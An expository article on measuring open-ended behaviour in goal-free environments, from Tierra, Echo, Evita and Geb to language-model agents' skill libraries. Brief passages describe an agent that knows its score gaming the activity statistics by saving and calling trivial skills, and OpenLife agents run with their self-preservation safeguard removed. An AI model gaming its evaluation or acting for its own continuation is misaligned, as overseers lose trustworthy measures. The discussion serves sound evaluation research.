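# Scoring AI agents in unbounded environments that have no fixed goal

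## What there is to score when no goal is set

Scoring an AI agent in an unbounded environment means measuring what it does in a world that has no end state and sets no task. Ordinary benchmarks set a task, and their designers know what a correct result is before the agent begins. For example, a benchmark might give an agent a set of faulty computer programs, along with tests that the programs fail. The agent edits the code, the tests run again, and the score is the share of programs that now pass. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares most evaluations of this sort to exams, with a discrete task, a clean environment and a score within minutes or hours.

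In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. The island has hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and nothing that happens there counts as success. One of their thirteen agents reached the island's highest point within a few hours. Another never set foot on a raised platform in thirty hours and spent most of that time arranging the cubes into pictures, including a compass, a butterfly and a sailboat. Scoring these agents requires measuring something other than success, such as the variety of what they did, how long their inventions stayed in use, what they gathered or what they learned to do.

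### Tierra, and whether anything was still happening

Researchers in artificial life met this problem in the early 1990s. They study life-like processes by building them, mostly as computer simulations, though *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) also counts work in robotics and chemistry. Much of the field evolves populations of simple programs, and many researchers leave out a fitness function, the explicit rule that decides which individuals may reproduce. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explained that organisms cannot invent their own criteria of selection if the programmer fixes them. But without a fitness function, the simulation also has no score.

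Ray's system, Tierra, is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Each copy received small slices of processor time, and whenever the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly old ones and ones that made errors. Random bit flips introduced variation, some of them during copying, at a rate of about one per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs that left more copies became more common, and the system had no other standard for success.

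Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could cause a program to misidentify its end and copy only its first 45 instructions, which left out the copying routine. The offspring still reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. Resistant hosts evolved, then hyper-parasites that captured the parasites' processor time, then groups whose members could reproduce only together, and finally cheats that invaded the groups. Other programs became shorter. According to the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Ray, who had planned none of these types, described the result as open-ended evolution.

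Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports that each run of Tierra eventually reached a stasis in which the only new variants were selectively neutral, meaning that they made no difference to reproduction. Taylor finds the same pattern across the field, with a burst of activity followed by a quasi-stable state with no further qualitative change. Avida, a system that Tierra inspired, did evolve complex features, but the drive towards complexity came from its experimenters, who had set up nine progressively more complex rewards.

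Stasis is hard to establish because new programs keep appearing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish analysed a Tierra run of six billion instructions in which program length rose from 80 instructions to 526, but found no growth in complexity. Standish measured complexity by counting the positions at which changing the instruction could alter how a program interacts with others. The 80-instruction ancestor had 62 such positions, while a late program of 397 instructions had 28. Standish conceded that the result depends heavily on how one defines a program's behaviour, and that real complexity might take much longer to accumulate.

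*Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports that participants at a 2015 workshop in York disagreed about such systems. Some wanted to presume them unbounded until somebody showed otherwise, since they might need only more time and larger worlds. Others thought the systems lacked some essential ingredient. Longer observation cannot settle this by itself, because no finite run can prove that a quantity will keep rising. Researchers therefore wanted a test. The best-known candidate, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's activity statistics, tracks how long the components of a system persist. But *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still describes telling whether a system is unbounded as arguably the field's primary concern.

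### What open-endedness means

Open-endedness is the continued production of new kinds of things without settling into a fixed state or cycle. This definition is close to the loose one in the York report and omits conditions that some researchers add, such as that the most complex organisms grow more complex over time. Soros and colleagues list several rival definitions, one of which requires only that the number of possible types far exceed the number of individuals. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) drops the requirement of evolution and defines the property relative to an observer, for whom the products must stay both new and learnable. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus, and cites a view that researchers should study the mechanisms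 behind open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it. That view has some merit, but researchers looking for mechanisms still need some way to tell which systems have the property.

A more practical response is to sort open-endedness into types. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) proposes four, named after a 2018 workshop in Tokyo. Each type is defined by something the system must keep producing, rather than produce only once.

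- Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions: the system keeps producing things, or relations between things, of a sort that it did not contain before, as Tierra did for a while with its parasites.
- Evolution of evolvability: the capacity to evolve itself changes, so that later generations can adapt in ways that earlier ones could not.
- Major transitions: things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole and can no longer reproduce without it, as happened when single cells gave rise to multicellular life.
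- Semantic evolution: meanings shift within the system, as when users of a photo-sharing site combine old tags into new ones.

Semantic evolution was the new category on the list, and both of its examples came from records of human activity. Packard and colleagues acknowledge that the word "interesting" is vague and subjective. They need it because a very simple program by Arend Hintze keeps producing new entities that are all different but statistically much the same, which shows that counting novelties is not enough. Hintze concluded that the field should define complexity and diversity properly and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, welcomes the call for definitions but rejects Hintze's other conclusion.

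### Language models in sandbox worlds

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and the ability to act in an environment. A sandbox world is a simulated environment that lets an agent do many things but requires none of them. *The Energy Society* (2026) gives Generative Agents as a central example. Characters in this simulation store their experiences as text, reflect on them and plan their days. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when researchers move from assigned roles to open environments of this kind, their question changes from how well a team performs within a given structure to what structure emerges.

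The two lines of work have begun to merge. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) run six language-model agents on the real internet and present them as artificial life. They argue that a single-number reward is the wrong measure where there is no fixed objective, and have a language model appraise each agent's experience in words. The ancestor program in Ray's Tierra could only copy itself, so whatever appeared later had arisen in Tierra. Language-model agents, however, start with a vast stock of human knowledge and habits, and any measure is affected by the possibility that much of what they do in a new world did not originate there.

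### Three arrangements without a fixed goal

People describe at least three different arrangements as goal-free, and a score means something different in each.

Some agents have to maximize a number with no upper limit, such as money or factory output. Cloos and colleagues set a similar task after the thirty hours were over, when they gave each agent one more hour and, among other tests, asked it to build as many five-block towers as possible. The most successful agent built 16. Agents with such a task have a goal, though no point at which it is complete, so two agents can be compared simply by comparing their scores.

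Some agents set their own tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, prompts a language model to propose what to attempt next. Its developers instructed it to set itself tasks but don't choose them. A success rate means little for such an agent, because it also chooses how difficult its tasks are.

Some agents receive no instruction about what to do. On the island, the opening message was "Begin", and a program prompted the assistant to continue whenever it stopped. But a file in the agent's workspace described it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring, so Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file to see how far the behaviour depended on it. OpenLife assigns no task either, but its agents have a reason to look for money, because an agent that exhausts its monthly budget counts as dead and the designers removed a default clause against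 self-preservation.

Confusing these arrangements leads to bad inferences. For example, a competent agent told to maximize its bank balance will accumulate resources, but this is very weak evidence of how an agent given no orders would behave.

### Counting what nobody listed

A measure needs its units and dimensions fixed in advance, but an open-ended system produces things that nobody listed. Packard and colleagues ask how statistics on an evolving population could register a new kind of entity when they can cover only the kinds that somebody specified beforehand. David Ackley argued at York that if the scorer decides at the start that the components are, say, individual programs, the scorer will miss a major transition, because the new and larger individual is not among the things being counted.

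The island has the same problem. Cloos and colleagues watched recordings of their agents, listed the recurring activities and had a language model label every run from that list. They note that the fixed list limits how much diversity the measure can distinguish. If an agent invented an activity that wasn't on the list, the model would either give it the nearest existing label or leave it uncounted.

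There are partial remedies. A designer can define an enormous space of possible entities and start the system in a small corner of it, which works until the system exhausts the space. An algorithm can learn the units from the data afterwards, as Bedau and others did when they extracted clusters of related inventions from patent records. Or a language model can describe what happened in its own words, as in OpenLife. The units still depend on the designer of the space, the learning algorithm or the judging model, and each has its own blind spots.

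Five questions follow from all this, and a measure of open-ended behaviour is worth about as much as its answers to them.

1. What does the measure count, and who chose it? Length and working complexity gave opposite impressions of the same Tierra run, and neither was a mistake in arithmetic.

2. What would chance produce? Copying errors create new programs for ever, even in a population that has stopped adapting, so a tally of new programs would keep climbing through Tierra's stasis. Artificial-life researchers answer with a neutral shadow, a control run that has the same births and mutations but random selection. It is less obvious what the counterpart would be for a single agent that writes notes to itself.

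3. Where is the ceiling? The ceiling of a measure is the highest value that it can take because of how somebody defined it, whatever the agent does. A list of forty activities cannot yield a forty-first, and a flat curve may mean only that the list has run out. A rising curve calls for caution too. The York report recommends claims of a modest form, for instance that a quantity rose without sign of a bound up to a stated time.

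4. How much comes from the model's training and not from the world? Changkun (2026), a software engineer, repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude built Conway's Game of Life every time, and Codex built a to-do app every time. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) likewise found that some models fell into one pattern of behaviour in every run. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorized examples cannot explain everything on their island, which no model had seen before. Six of the agents learned there to throw a block in mid-jump, which sends it much higher, and the designers had not known that their simulator allowed it. That is good evidence for that technique. It does not help with the bowling and the basketball, which the agents plainly brought with them.

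5. Could an agent that knew the score inflate it? Some measures are absurdly easy to satisfy. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) proves that a trivial program which prints every possible string in order counts as open-ended under a class of complexity measures. The York report gives another case, strings of bits in an environment that favours longer strings, which would go on evolving "new" adaptive traits indefinitely. Tierra's programs could not read Ray's paper and aim for such loopholes. Language-model agents can read, and the OpenLife team did not hide the purpose of the experiment from theirs. Several of the agents took an interest in the research and proposed changes to the infrastructure, some of which the team adopted.

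## Evolutionary activity in Echo, Evita and the fossil record

To separate useful innovations from the constant stream of changes that copying errors produce, Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, attached a counter to each component of an evolving system. The counter rose while the component stayed in use. They looked only at components whose counters had passed a threshold, reasoning that most useless innovations disappear before reaching it. A steady flow of components past the threshold would then show that the system was still producing useful innovations, even though nobody had specified in advance what would be useful.

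### Bugs with counters on their genes

Bedau and Packard tried this on a simulated world of "strategic bugs", a grid of 128 by 128 squares on which lumps of food appear at random. A bug can distinguish four levels of food on its own square and on each of the four adjacent ones, so it can meet 1,024 different situations. Its genome is a table that specifies how far and in which direction to move in each situation. Bugs use up food by moving and by staying alive. A bug reproduces when it has stored enough food and dies when it runs out.

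Each entry in a bug's table has a counter that rises by one whenever the bug meets that situation and makes the listed move. Offspring inherit the entry with its count, so the count covers use along a whole lineage. A mutation resets the counter to zero. Bedau and Packard counted use because a gene can survive for a long time without doing anything. Each move uses up some of a bug's resources, so a move that bugs keep making over many generations very probably brings in at least as much as it uses.

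Bedau and Packard then plotted how many genes had each level of use over time. Most genes were just above zero, while the useful ones formed steadily climbing bands, which they called activity waves. They looked at the plot and chose a threshold of 75 uses, above the level of most genes. Their measure of evolutionary activity was, in effect, the share of genes whose count was at the threshold at a given moment. They reported that a wide range of thresholds gave similar patterns, but a threshold chosen by eye does not independently confirm that the genes above it are there because they are useful.

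### The formulas

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, replaced use with age so that they could compare simulations with fossils, for which there are no records of use. In this version a component gains one unit of activity in every time step in which it exists:

aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(1) + Δᵢ(2) + … + Δᵢ(t)

Here i labels the component and t is the current time step. Δᵢ(k) is 1 if component i exists at step k and 0 otherwise, so the activity aᵢ(t) is the component's age. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley specifies that a component's activity becomes zero when it goes extinct.

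- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0, which means the number that exist at time t.
- Total cumulative activity is A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), the sum of the activities of all existing components.
- Mean activity is Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t).
- New activity is A_new(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) / D(t), where the sum covers only components with an activity between a₀ and a₁. The lower limit, a₀, is the smallest activity that counts as evidence of usefulness. Above the upper limit, a₁, a component no longer counts as new.

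*Quantifying the Extent and Intensity of Adaptive Evolution* (Bedau, 1999) distinguishes the extent of evolution, which is how much adaptive structure the system holds, from its intensity, which is how fast new structure arrives. Total and mean activity measure extent, and new activity measures intensity. Extent can keep growing while intensity is zero if old components persist and no new ones join them. A system that keeps replacing good components with better ones may have high intensity and hardly any extent.

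### Echo and its neutral shadow

Echo is a simulation that John Holland built to show how natural selection can create complex structures. Its agents carry a chromosome made of letters, which are also the world's resources, so an agent must collect enough of them to copy its chromosome. Parts of the chromosome are tags that other agents can detect, and other parts are hidden conditions. When one agent's condition matches another's tag, the two may fight, trade or mate. The loser of a fight dies unless it escapes, and the winner takes its resources. How well a chromosome does therefore depends on which others are around. Bedau and colleagues chose Echo because they thought it was an especially promising candidate for complex adaptive evolution.

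Some genotypes last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues gave each Echo run a neutral shadow with its own population. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, and whenever an agent dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies. Shadow creatures have no location, collect no resources and never interact. They have only a genotype, which serves as a label, and the dates of their births, reproductions and deaths. A genotype can therefore become old or common in the shadow only by chance.

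Bedau and colleagues used the shadow partly to find the threshold. They pooled all the activity values from a run and compared their distribution with that of the run's shadow. Low values were more common in the shadow and high values were more common in Echo, so the two curves crossed at the activity level that was equally likely to have come from either population. In one run this was about 210,000 time steps, and they set a₀ at 170,000 and a₁ at 250,000, a margin on each side of 5% of the distance from the crossing point to the highest activity in either population. Luck is the more likely explanation for values in the part of that window below the crossing point, so the threshold is less strict than it sounds.

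They also subtracted the shadow's new and mean activity from Echo's. They took any remainder as evidence of adaptation and recorded zero where nothing remained.

### Absent, bounded and unbounded activity

After these corrections, Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Systems in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | Echo with mutation rates near 0 or 1, or with very little interaction and a very low tax; all of Echo's shadows |
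| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a higher tax |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | Families in the fossil record |

Total activity is the product of diversity and mean activity, so it grows without limit in class 3, where diversity is unbounded. Unbounded mean activity would have the same effect. Bedau and colleagues had never observed that case, but Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* later added it to class 3. The numbering varies between authors. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* uses four classes and puts the biosphere in the fourth.

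A statistic is "unbounded" here if the highest value it has reached so far, divided by the elapsed time, stays above zero in the limit of infinite time. Its record must therefore grow at least in proportion to time, so a quantity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it would rise forever. "Positive" means that the average over time does not fall to zero. Since both definitions refer to infinite time, every actual classification is an extrapolation from a trend.

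Bedau and colleagues varied three of Echo's settings: the mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and a metabolic tax that drains resources. With almost no mutation, one genotype fills the world and ages by one unit per step, so raw mean activity climbs indefinitely although nothing is changing. This shows why the shadow is needed as a control. Its mean activity climbs at the same rate, so subtracting it leaves zero. With a mutation rate near 1, almost every child has a new genotype and no genotype lasts long enough for selection to matter, so Echo and its shadow again look alike.

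Adaptation appeared between these extremes. At mutation rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, with an interaction probability of at least 0.5 and a tax between 0.15 and 0.4, new and mean activity were clearly higher than in the shadow. Diversity was lower because selection removes poor genotypes. Diversity levelled off in every run, so Echo never reached class 3.

That last result is largely due to the size of the world. Resources arrive in Echo at a fixed rate and every agent needs some, which limits the population. There cannot be more genotypes than agents, so diversity would have reached a limit however inventive the agents were. Maley points out that artificial worlds usually fill up and use all the available energy, while life on Earth leaves most sunlight unused and may still be far from its limits. Maley therefore proposes judging a system only during its growth phase. This is a fairer comparison,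 but someone has to decide when the growth phase ends.

### Fossils without a shadow

For the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues of when taxonomic families, the groups ranked above genera, first and last appeared. Michael Benton's covers 7,111 families from all kingdoms, and Jack Sepkoski's covers 3,358 families of marine animals. Species would have been more informative, but the records for families are much more complete. From the Cambrian explosion onwards, diversity rose despite the mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and the mean age of families stayed bounded. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1998) had earlier found a similar contrast, with cumulative activity growing in the biosphere but not in two artificial systems.

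The fossil record has no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues argued that it doesn't need one, because a badly adapted family would probably go extinct before it left any fossils. They therefore treated every family in the catalogues as adaptive from its first appearance. This assumes much of what the shadow was supposed to test. A family tree whose branches split slightly more often than they die out, entirely at random, would also show rising diversity, a steady supply of young families and a bounded mean age. Bedau and colleagues also mention the "pull of the present", a sampling bias that arises because recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones. The class 3 verdict is decent evidence that the number of families has grown, but evidence that adaptation drove the growth has to come from the rest of biology.

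Maley's toy models show that growth in diversity and activity can mean little. In the first, 32-bit genotypes spread over an empty grid without selection, changing one bit at each reproduction. Diversity rose until Maley stopped the run with the grid half full. In the third, "parasites" spread over a fixed landscape of "hosts", and parasites that matched their host better displaced those that matched it worse. Diversity and mean activity rose without sign of a bound and new activity stayed positive, so Maley called it the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. New activity was still lower than in the shadow, though, so the claim relied on extrapolating to the point where the two would cross. Maley's main conclusion was that nobody would accept such a system as open-ended, partly because nothing it produced could surprise anyone.

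### Evita and the choice of components

Evita is a simplified relative of Tierra. Bedau and Brown (1999), in *Visualizing Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, ran it on a 40-by-40 grid that holds up to 1,600 self-copying programs. Programs cannot run each other's code, so there are no parasites. They compete only for space, so they succeed by copying faster. A program that finds no free square nearby replaces one of its oldest neighbours.

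Bedau and Brown measured a genotype's activity by adding up its share of the population over time. A genotype that makes up half the population for 100 steps gains 50 units. They compared Evita with a neutral version that had the same rates of reproduction and mutation. Apart from the original ancestor, the most active genotypes in Evita reached about a thousand times the activity of those in the neutral version. By reading the code of these highly active programs, Bedau and Brown could also explain why each had won. Some were shorter than their rivals. Others had "unrolled the loop", a trick human programmers also use, copying two instructions on each pass to spend less time jumping back to the start.

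Bedau and Brown do not assign Evita to any of the three classes. Evita mainly shows that the waves are good at picking out real improvements but can fail badly if the wrong component is tracked. In a run of 178,000 steps, an improved loop-unroller of 22 instructions took over the world at around step 40,000. The plot shows no large waves for the next 40,000 steps, even though the successful method persisted. Two of the program's instructions had no effect, so mutations there produced many variants that behaved identically and soon replaced one another. Each variant counted as a separate component, so none accumulated much activity. In another run, seven such variants arose together, and Bedau and Brown note that pooling them would have produced a single large wave.

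The most common objection to activity statistics is that researchers choose the components case by case. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* calls the selection arbitrary. Bedau and Packard had already shown that counters on stretches of DNA with no function would register activity where there is no adaptation, and that counters on single genes would miss a useful new combination of old ones. Their rule was to count only units with a function, which assumes that the researcher can recognize which units have one.

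Bedau and colleagues replied in 1998 that activity always belongs to a chosen level, and that one system may fall into different classes at different levels. They thought that researchers usually understand existing simulations well enough to choose a sensible level, and that later analysis has already identified the relevant units for fossils. They also argued that a large innovation leaves traces at lower levels. Anyone counting cell types, for example, would have noticed a surge when multicellular life appeared. They found no such surge in Echo, so they concluded that it probably had no higher-level innovation.

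The argument from traces is reasonable for very large events but less convincing for ordinary ones, because in Evita a method of copying dominated the world for 40,000 steps and left almost no trace in the genotype counts. A sensible precaution is to compute the statistics at two or more levels and distrust any conclusion that holds at only one.

### A skill library over five sessions

Many language-model agents keep a skill library, a store of programs or written procedures saved for reuse. Bedau and Packard suggested something similar in 1992, which was to attach counters to ideas and, in mathematics, to theorems. A theorem's counter would go up by one each time somebody used it to prove another theorem. All the systems that Channon lists as having undergone the test are simulations, from Tierra-like programs to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so applying the statistics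 to an agent's skills is an extrapolation.

Suppose an agent uses skill 1 in all five of its sessions, skill 2 in sessions 1 and 2, skill 3 in sessions 3 to 5, and skill 4 only in session 5. A skill counts as live in each session where the agent uses it.

| Session | Live skills (activity) | Diversity | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | skill 1 (1), skill 2 (1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | skill 1 (2), skill 2 (2) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
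| 3 | skill 1 (3), skill 3 (1) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | skill 1 (4), skill 3 (2) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | skill 1 (5), skill 3 (3), skill 4 (1) | 3 | 9 | 3 |

If the window for new activity ran from 2 to 3, only skill 3 would fall inside it at session 5, so new activity would be 3 divided by 3, or 1.

These numbers depend on when a skill counts as existing. Suppose the file for skill 2 is still in the library at session 5. If activity counts presence, skill 2 has an activity of 5, the total is 14 and the mean is 3.5. If activity counts use but skills stay live while their files remain, skill 2 keeps its activity of 2, the total is 11 and the mean is 2.75. Channon advises treating a component as existing only while it is in use, which gives the figures in the table. That seems right for skills, because keeping an old file uses almost no resources. Bedau and Packard noticed the same thing about scientific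 articles, which never leave the literature.

The most direct way to build a shadow for this log is to copy the timing of arrivals and removals but pick at random which skill to remove. Only one removal occurred, after session 2, when skills 1 and 2 were both two sessions old. Whichever of them the shadow removes, it ends session 5 with three skills of activities 5, 3 and 1. Its total is 9 and its mean is 3, as in the real log, so the excess is zero. This log therefore contains no statistical evidence that the agent had good reasons to drop skill 2, although it may have had them.

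Another possible shadow keeps every skill in the library and, for each session, randomly picks as many skills as the agent actually used. At least one of the two original skills would then be used in all five sessions about 61% of the time, so Skill 1's use in all five is unremarkable.

A longer log would help with the small numbers, but other difficulties would remain.

Births in Echo's shadow can follow the real run because a shadow genotype is only a label. But skills depend on one another, so if skill 4 calls skill 3, a shadow that has already removed skill 3 cannot contain a working skill 4.

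In Echo, mutation is blind and selection comes afterwards, so making selection random removes adaptation. A language model does much of the selection as it writes, because its training makes it more likely to produce programs that work. A library with random removals would therefore still contain many competent programs, and comparing it with the real library would test only how well the agent chooses among its skills, not how well it invents them.

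An agent may also reuse a skill for reasons unrelated to its merits, perhaps because the skill comes first in a list or because the instructions recommend reuse. Random picking removes these influences along with usefulness, so the excess over the shadow would reflect both. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the names and order of the skills and swapping their contents, but then the agent would behave differently, and the control would be a new experiment instead of a shadow of the old run.

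### When a skill changes its job

The paper on random Boolean networks raises another objection, that components can acquire new functions or become obsolete while the statistics treat them as the same. Bedau and Packard had a partial answer, which is that a gene's wave gets steeper when organisms use the gene more often and goes flat when they stop using it. The whole plot can therefore reveal some changes of role, although the single number for evolutionary activity does not. Even the plot does not show a gene's change of function if organisms use the gene as often as before.

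This is a serious problem for skills, because agents edit them. Under the 1992 rule any mutation resets the counter, so a skill that an agent improved every session would always look new, even if the agent relied on it more than on anything else. If edits do not reset the counter, it may combine the activity of a series of unrelated programs that shared a file name. An experimenter could give each skill a separate counter for each kind of task it is used for, but a person or a model would then have to decide which tasks are of the same kind.

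### What persistence is worth for an agent

Measuring persistence can also miss useful components. In Maley's fourth model, hosts and parasites evolve against each other, so any successful mutation soon provokes a response that makes it useless. Mean activity was lower than in the shadow, even though selection was clearly occurring. Maley suggested counting young components that spread faster than anything in the shadow. A similar problem arises when an agent writes a script to get past a single obstacle, because the script may be the cleverest in its library and still never run again.

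Persistence is weaker evidence of usefulness for an agent than it was for the bugs. A bug that kept making pointless moves ran out of food, but most language-model agents can call a pointless skill every day with no penalty. Bedau and Packard warned that in other systems a wave indicates purpose only if persisting has some value.

An agent that knew how it was scored could exploit this. If it saved one trivial skill per session and called every skill it had saved, then after t sessions it would have t skills with a mean activity of (t + 1)/2, and both numbers would grow without limit. Comparison with the shadow would expose this trick, because a library without removals is identical to its shadow and the excess is zero. Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried to get unlifelike simulations into class 3, under a version of the test with Channon's revised normalization, and failed. They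 found a trade-off between innovation and persistence under simple fitness functions. Their failure is reassuring about simulations, but it may not carry over to agents, because nothing in those simulations was trying to pass the test.

The counters are easy to apply to an agent's skill library because they require only a log of calls. Unlike a simple count of saved skills, they distinguish skills the agent relies on from skills it saved once and stopped using. The three classes can't be applied yet because they depend on a shadow, and there is no obvious way to build one for a library that a language model writes. Until someone does, raw activity is best read as a description of an agent's habits.

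The statistics also don't measure resource accumulation or capability growth directly. Activity by presence records how long something has lasted, regardless of quantity, so ten thousand coins would gain one unit per session, just like a single coin. An agent that kept using the same three skills would have a steadily rising mean activity without being able to do anything new. New activity comes closer to measuring capability growth because it requires recent additions that have stayed in use, but only a test from the same starting resources could show that those additions let the agent do more.

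## Geb, the simulation that passed the test

In 1998 Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system had unbounded evolutionary activity, and they ranked building one that did among the highest priorities of artificial life. Three years later, in *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported that a simulation called Geb had met their criteria for such activity. Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test, revised it and ran Geb again.

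### Agents that mate, fight and turn

Geb's world is a 20-by-20 grid with edges that wrap around. Each square holds at most one agent, so there are never more than 400. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, kill the agent in front of it or reproduce with that agent. The world contains no food, and Channon set no fitness function. Whether an agent leaves offspring depends on what it and the agents around it do.

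Each agent has a small neural network that controls these actions and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agent's genome, a string of bits, holds rules for growing the network. Every network starts with three nodes. A rule applies to nodes whose labels begin with a particular pattern, and it can relabel a node, delete it or add a second one with new links. At the start of a run, every agent's genome is a single 0. Each child inherits a mixture of its parents' genomes with one bit flipped. The mixing also changes the length by one bit, so genomes can grow until they contain working rules.

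In every run, the first species to take over was made up of agents that turned in circles while trying to fight and mate. Their signals kept one another turning. Then "rebels" evolved whose networks picked up these signals, so they could turn towards the circling agents and attack. Counts of killing and mating suggested that more species followed, but Channon could say only that they differed from the earlier species while sharing features with them.

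To apply the activity statistics, Channon had to choose what to count as a component. Whole genomes would have been a poor choice because much of a genome has no effect, which was the problem in Evita. Channon counted only the rules that an agent's network could use, which are a small minority in a long genome. Even within those rules, the new labels can often change without effect, so Channon defined a component as the pattern that a rule matches plus its instructions for links, which is roughly an active gene.

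An agent in Geb could have at most 20 neurons, which bounded the number of active genes in the world from the start. Geb could therefore reach class 3 only if the genes' mean activity kept rising.

### The first pass and two faults

A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Total and mean activity rose much faster than in the neutral shadow, and new activity stayed positive, which put Geb in class 3. In two of the twenty runs the population nearly died out, and in a third a spreading mutation stopped the only surviving species from reproducing. Channon blamed the small population, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

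Channon did not accept Maley's earlier claim to have built such a system, because each of the two models scored lower than its shadow on one measure and was still filling its world when the run ended.

But Channon did not fully trust Geb's result either. The shadow started out identical to Geb, then ran separately for millions of steps. By the end it held a very different collection of genes, probably much less closely related to one another than Geb's were. Subtracting the shadow's activity therefore no longer showed what random selection would have done to Geb's actual genes.

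The other fault was using the mean. Suppose a world always has 50 genes, of which 49 are constantly replaced at an age of 10 steps and one survives forever. The surviving gene alone raises the mean by a fiftieth of a unit per step without limit, while the median never rises above 10. Channon therefore wanted the median to be unbounded too. With the original shadow, the median rose in both Geb and the shadow, and the difference between them was inconclusive.

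### Resetting the shadow

To keep the shadow from drifting far, Channon reset it every 1,000 steps. At each reset, the program records which genes are present in Geb and in the shadow, then replaces the shadow's population with a copy of Geb's. The shadow then runs with random selection until the next reset.

A shadow that keeps returning to Geb's state has no independent history, so subtracting its totals from Geb's would be meaningless. Channon instead made the comparison gene by gene:

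nᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − sᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is 1 if gene i is present in Geb at snapshot t and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ(t) is the same for the shadow. A gene gains a point when it survives in Geb but random selection has eliminated it from the shadow. It loses a point in the opposite case, and its score doesn't change if it survives in both. Its normalized activity is the sum of these points for as long as it remains in Geb. For example, a gene present in Geb at five snapshots but missing from the shadow at two of them has an activity of 2. Under the old method, it would have received credit for all five.

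This also gives a less arbitrary threshold for usefulness. A gene that makes no difference is as likely to disappear from Geb as from the shadow, so its score should drift around zero. The lowest score in a run therefore indicates how far chance can move a score in either direction. No score fell below −30 in any run, so Channon counted a gene as useful once its score reached +30. Each gene counted as new only once, at the snapshot where it reached that threshold.

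Channon ran Geb another twenty times with the new method. In a typical run the normalized total, mean and median all kept rising and new activity stayed positive, so Geb passed again. Five runs failed, three through near-extinction and two because the only remaining species stopped reproducing. The revised test is better than the original, and the result is good evidence that selection in Geb was still preserving new genes after eight million steps.

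### Why the pass settled little

Geb's success on the test did not persuade many people that the problem was solved. Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* quotes a 2017 article in which de Vladar, Santos and Szathmáry still held that models of evolution had failed to account for open-endedness.

The main reason is that nobody can see what Geb has produced. Channon lists following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking among its adaptations, but concedes that new behaviours become impossible in practice to identify as the networks grow. Taylor and colleagues report that at the York workshop, Channon asked the field for long sequences of evolved behaviours or artifacts that people could observe, and said that no system had conclusively shown one. Geb's agents have only five built-in actions, so however sophisticated their networks become, an onlooker just sees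 them moving around, mating and killing.

Arithmetic is another reason not to expect much. The number of genes in Geb's original world is bounded, so if new useful genes keep arriving, others must keep disappearing. The median can keep rising only if a growing share of the newcomers disappear long before they reach it. A world with an ageing core of genes and a fringe of short-lived additions would fit this description without looking very creative.

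A similar gap between measure and appearance exists in real organisms. Biologists have kept populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks for more than 70,000 generations, and evidence suggests that their fitness is still improving. But that fitness is relative to competitors. According to *The stagnation paradox*, evolved populations grown on their own yielded fewer cells than their ancestor did. Success in Geb also means doing better than the neighbours, so genes can keep proving useful while the population gets no better at anything an observer would care about.

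Lehman and Stanley (2012), in *Beyond Open-Endedness*, propose treating impressiveness as separate from open-endedness. The two are easy to confuse because natural evolution has both. On this view, a dull system could be open-ended, which is a fair defence of Geb but also makes passing the test a smaller achievement than it first appeared.

Geb is a single case. Pichler's computational ecosystem passed the original test, but Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to run the revised test on it. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports Bedau's view that the field has relatively few exemplars. It also reports Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument that researchers should start with general measures, such as activity, and then design others for the particular system.

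### Channon's five steps

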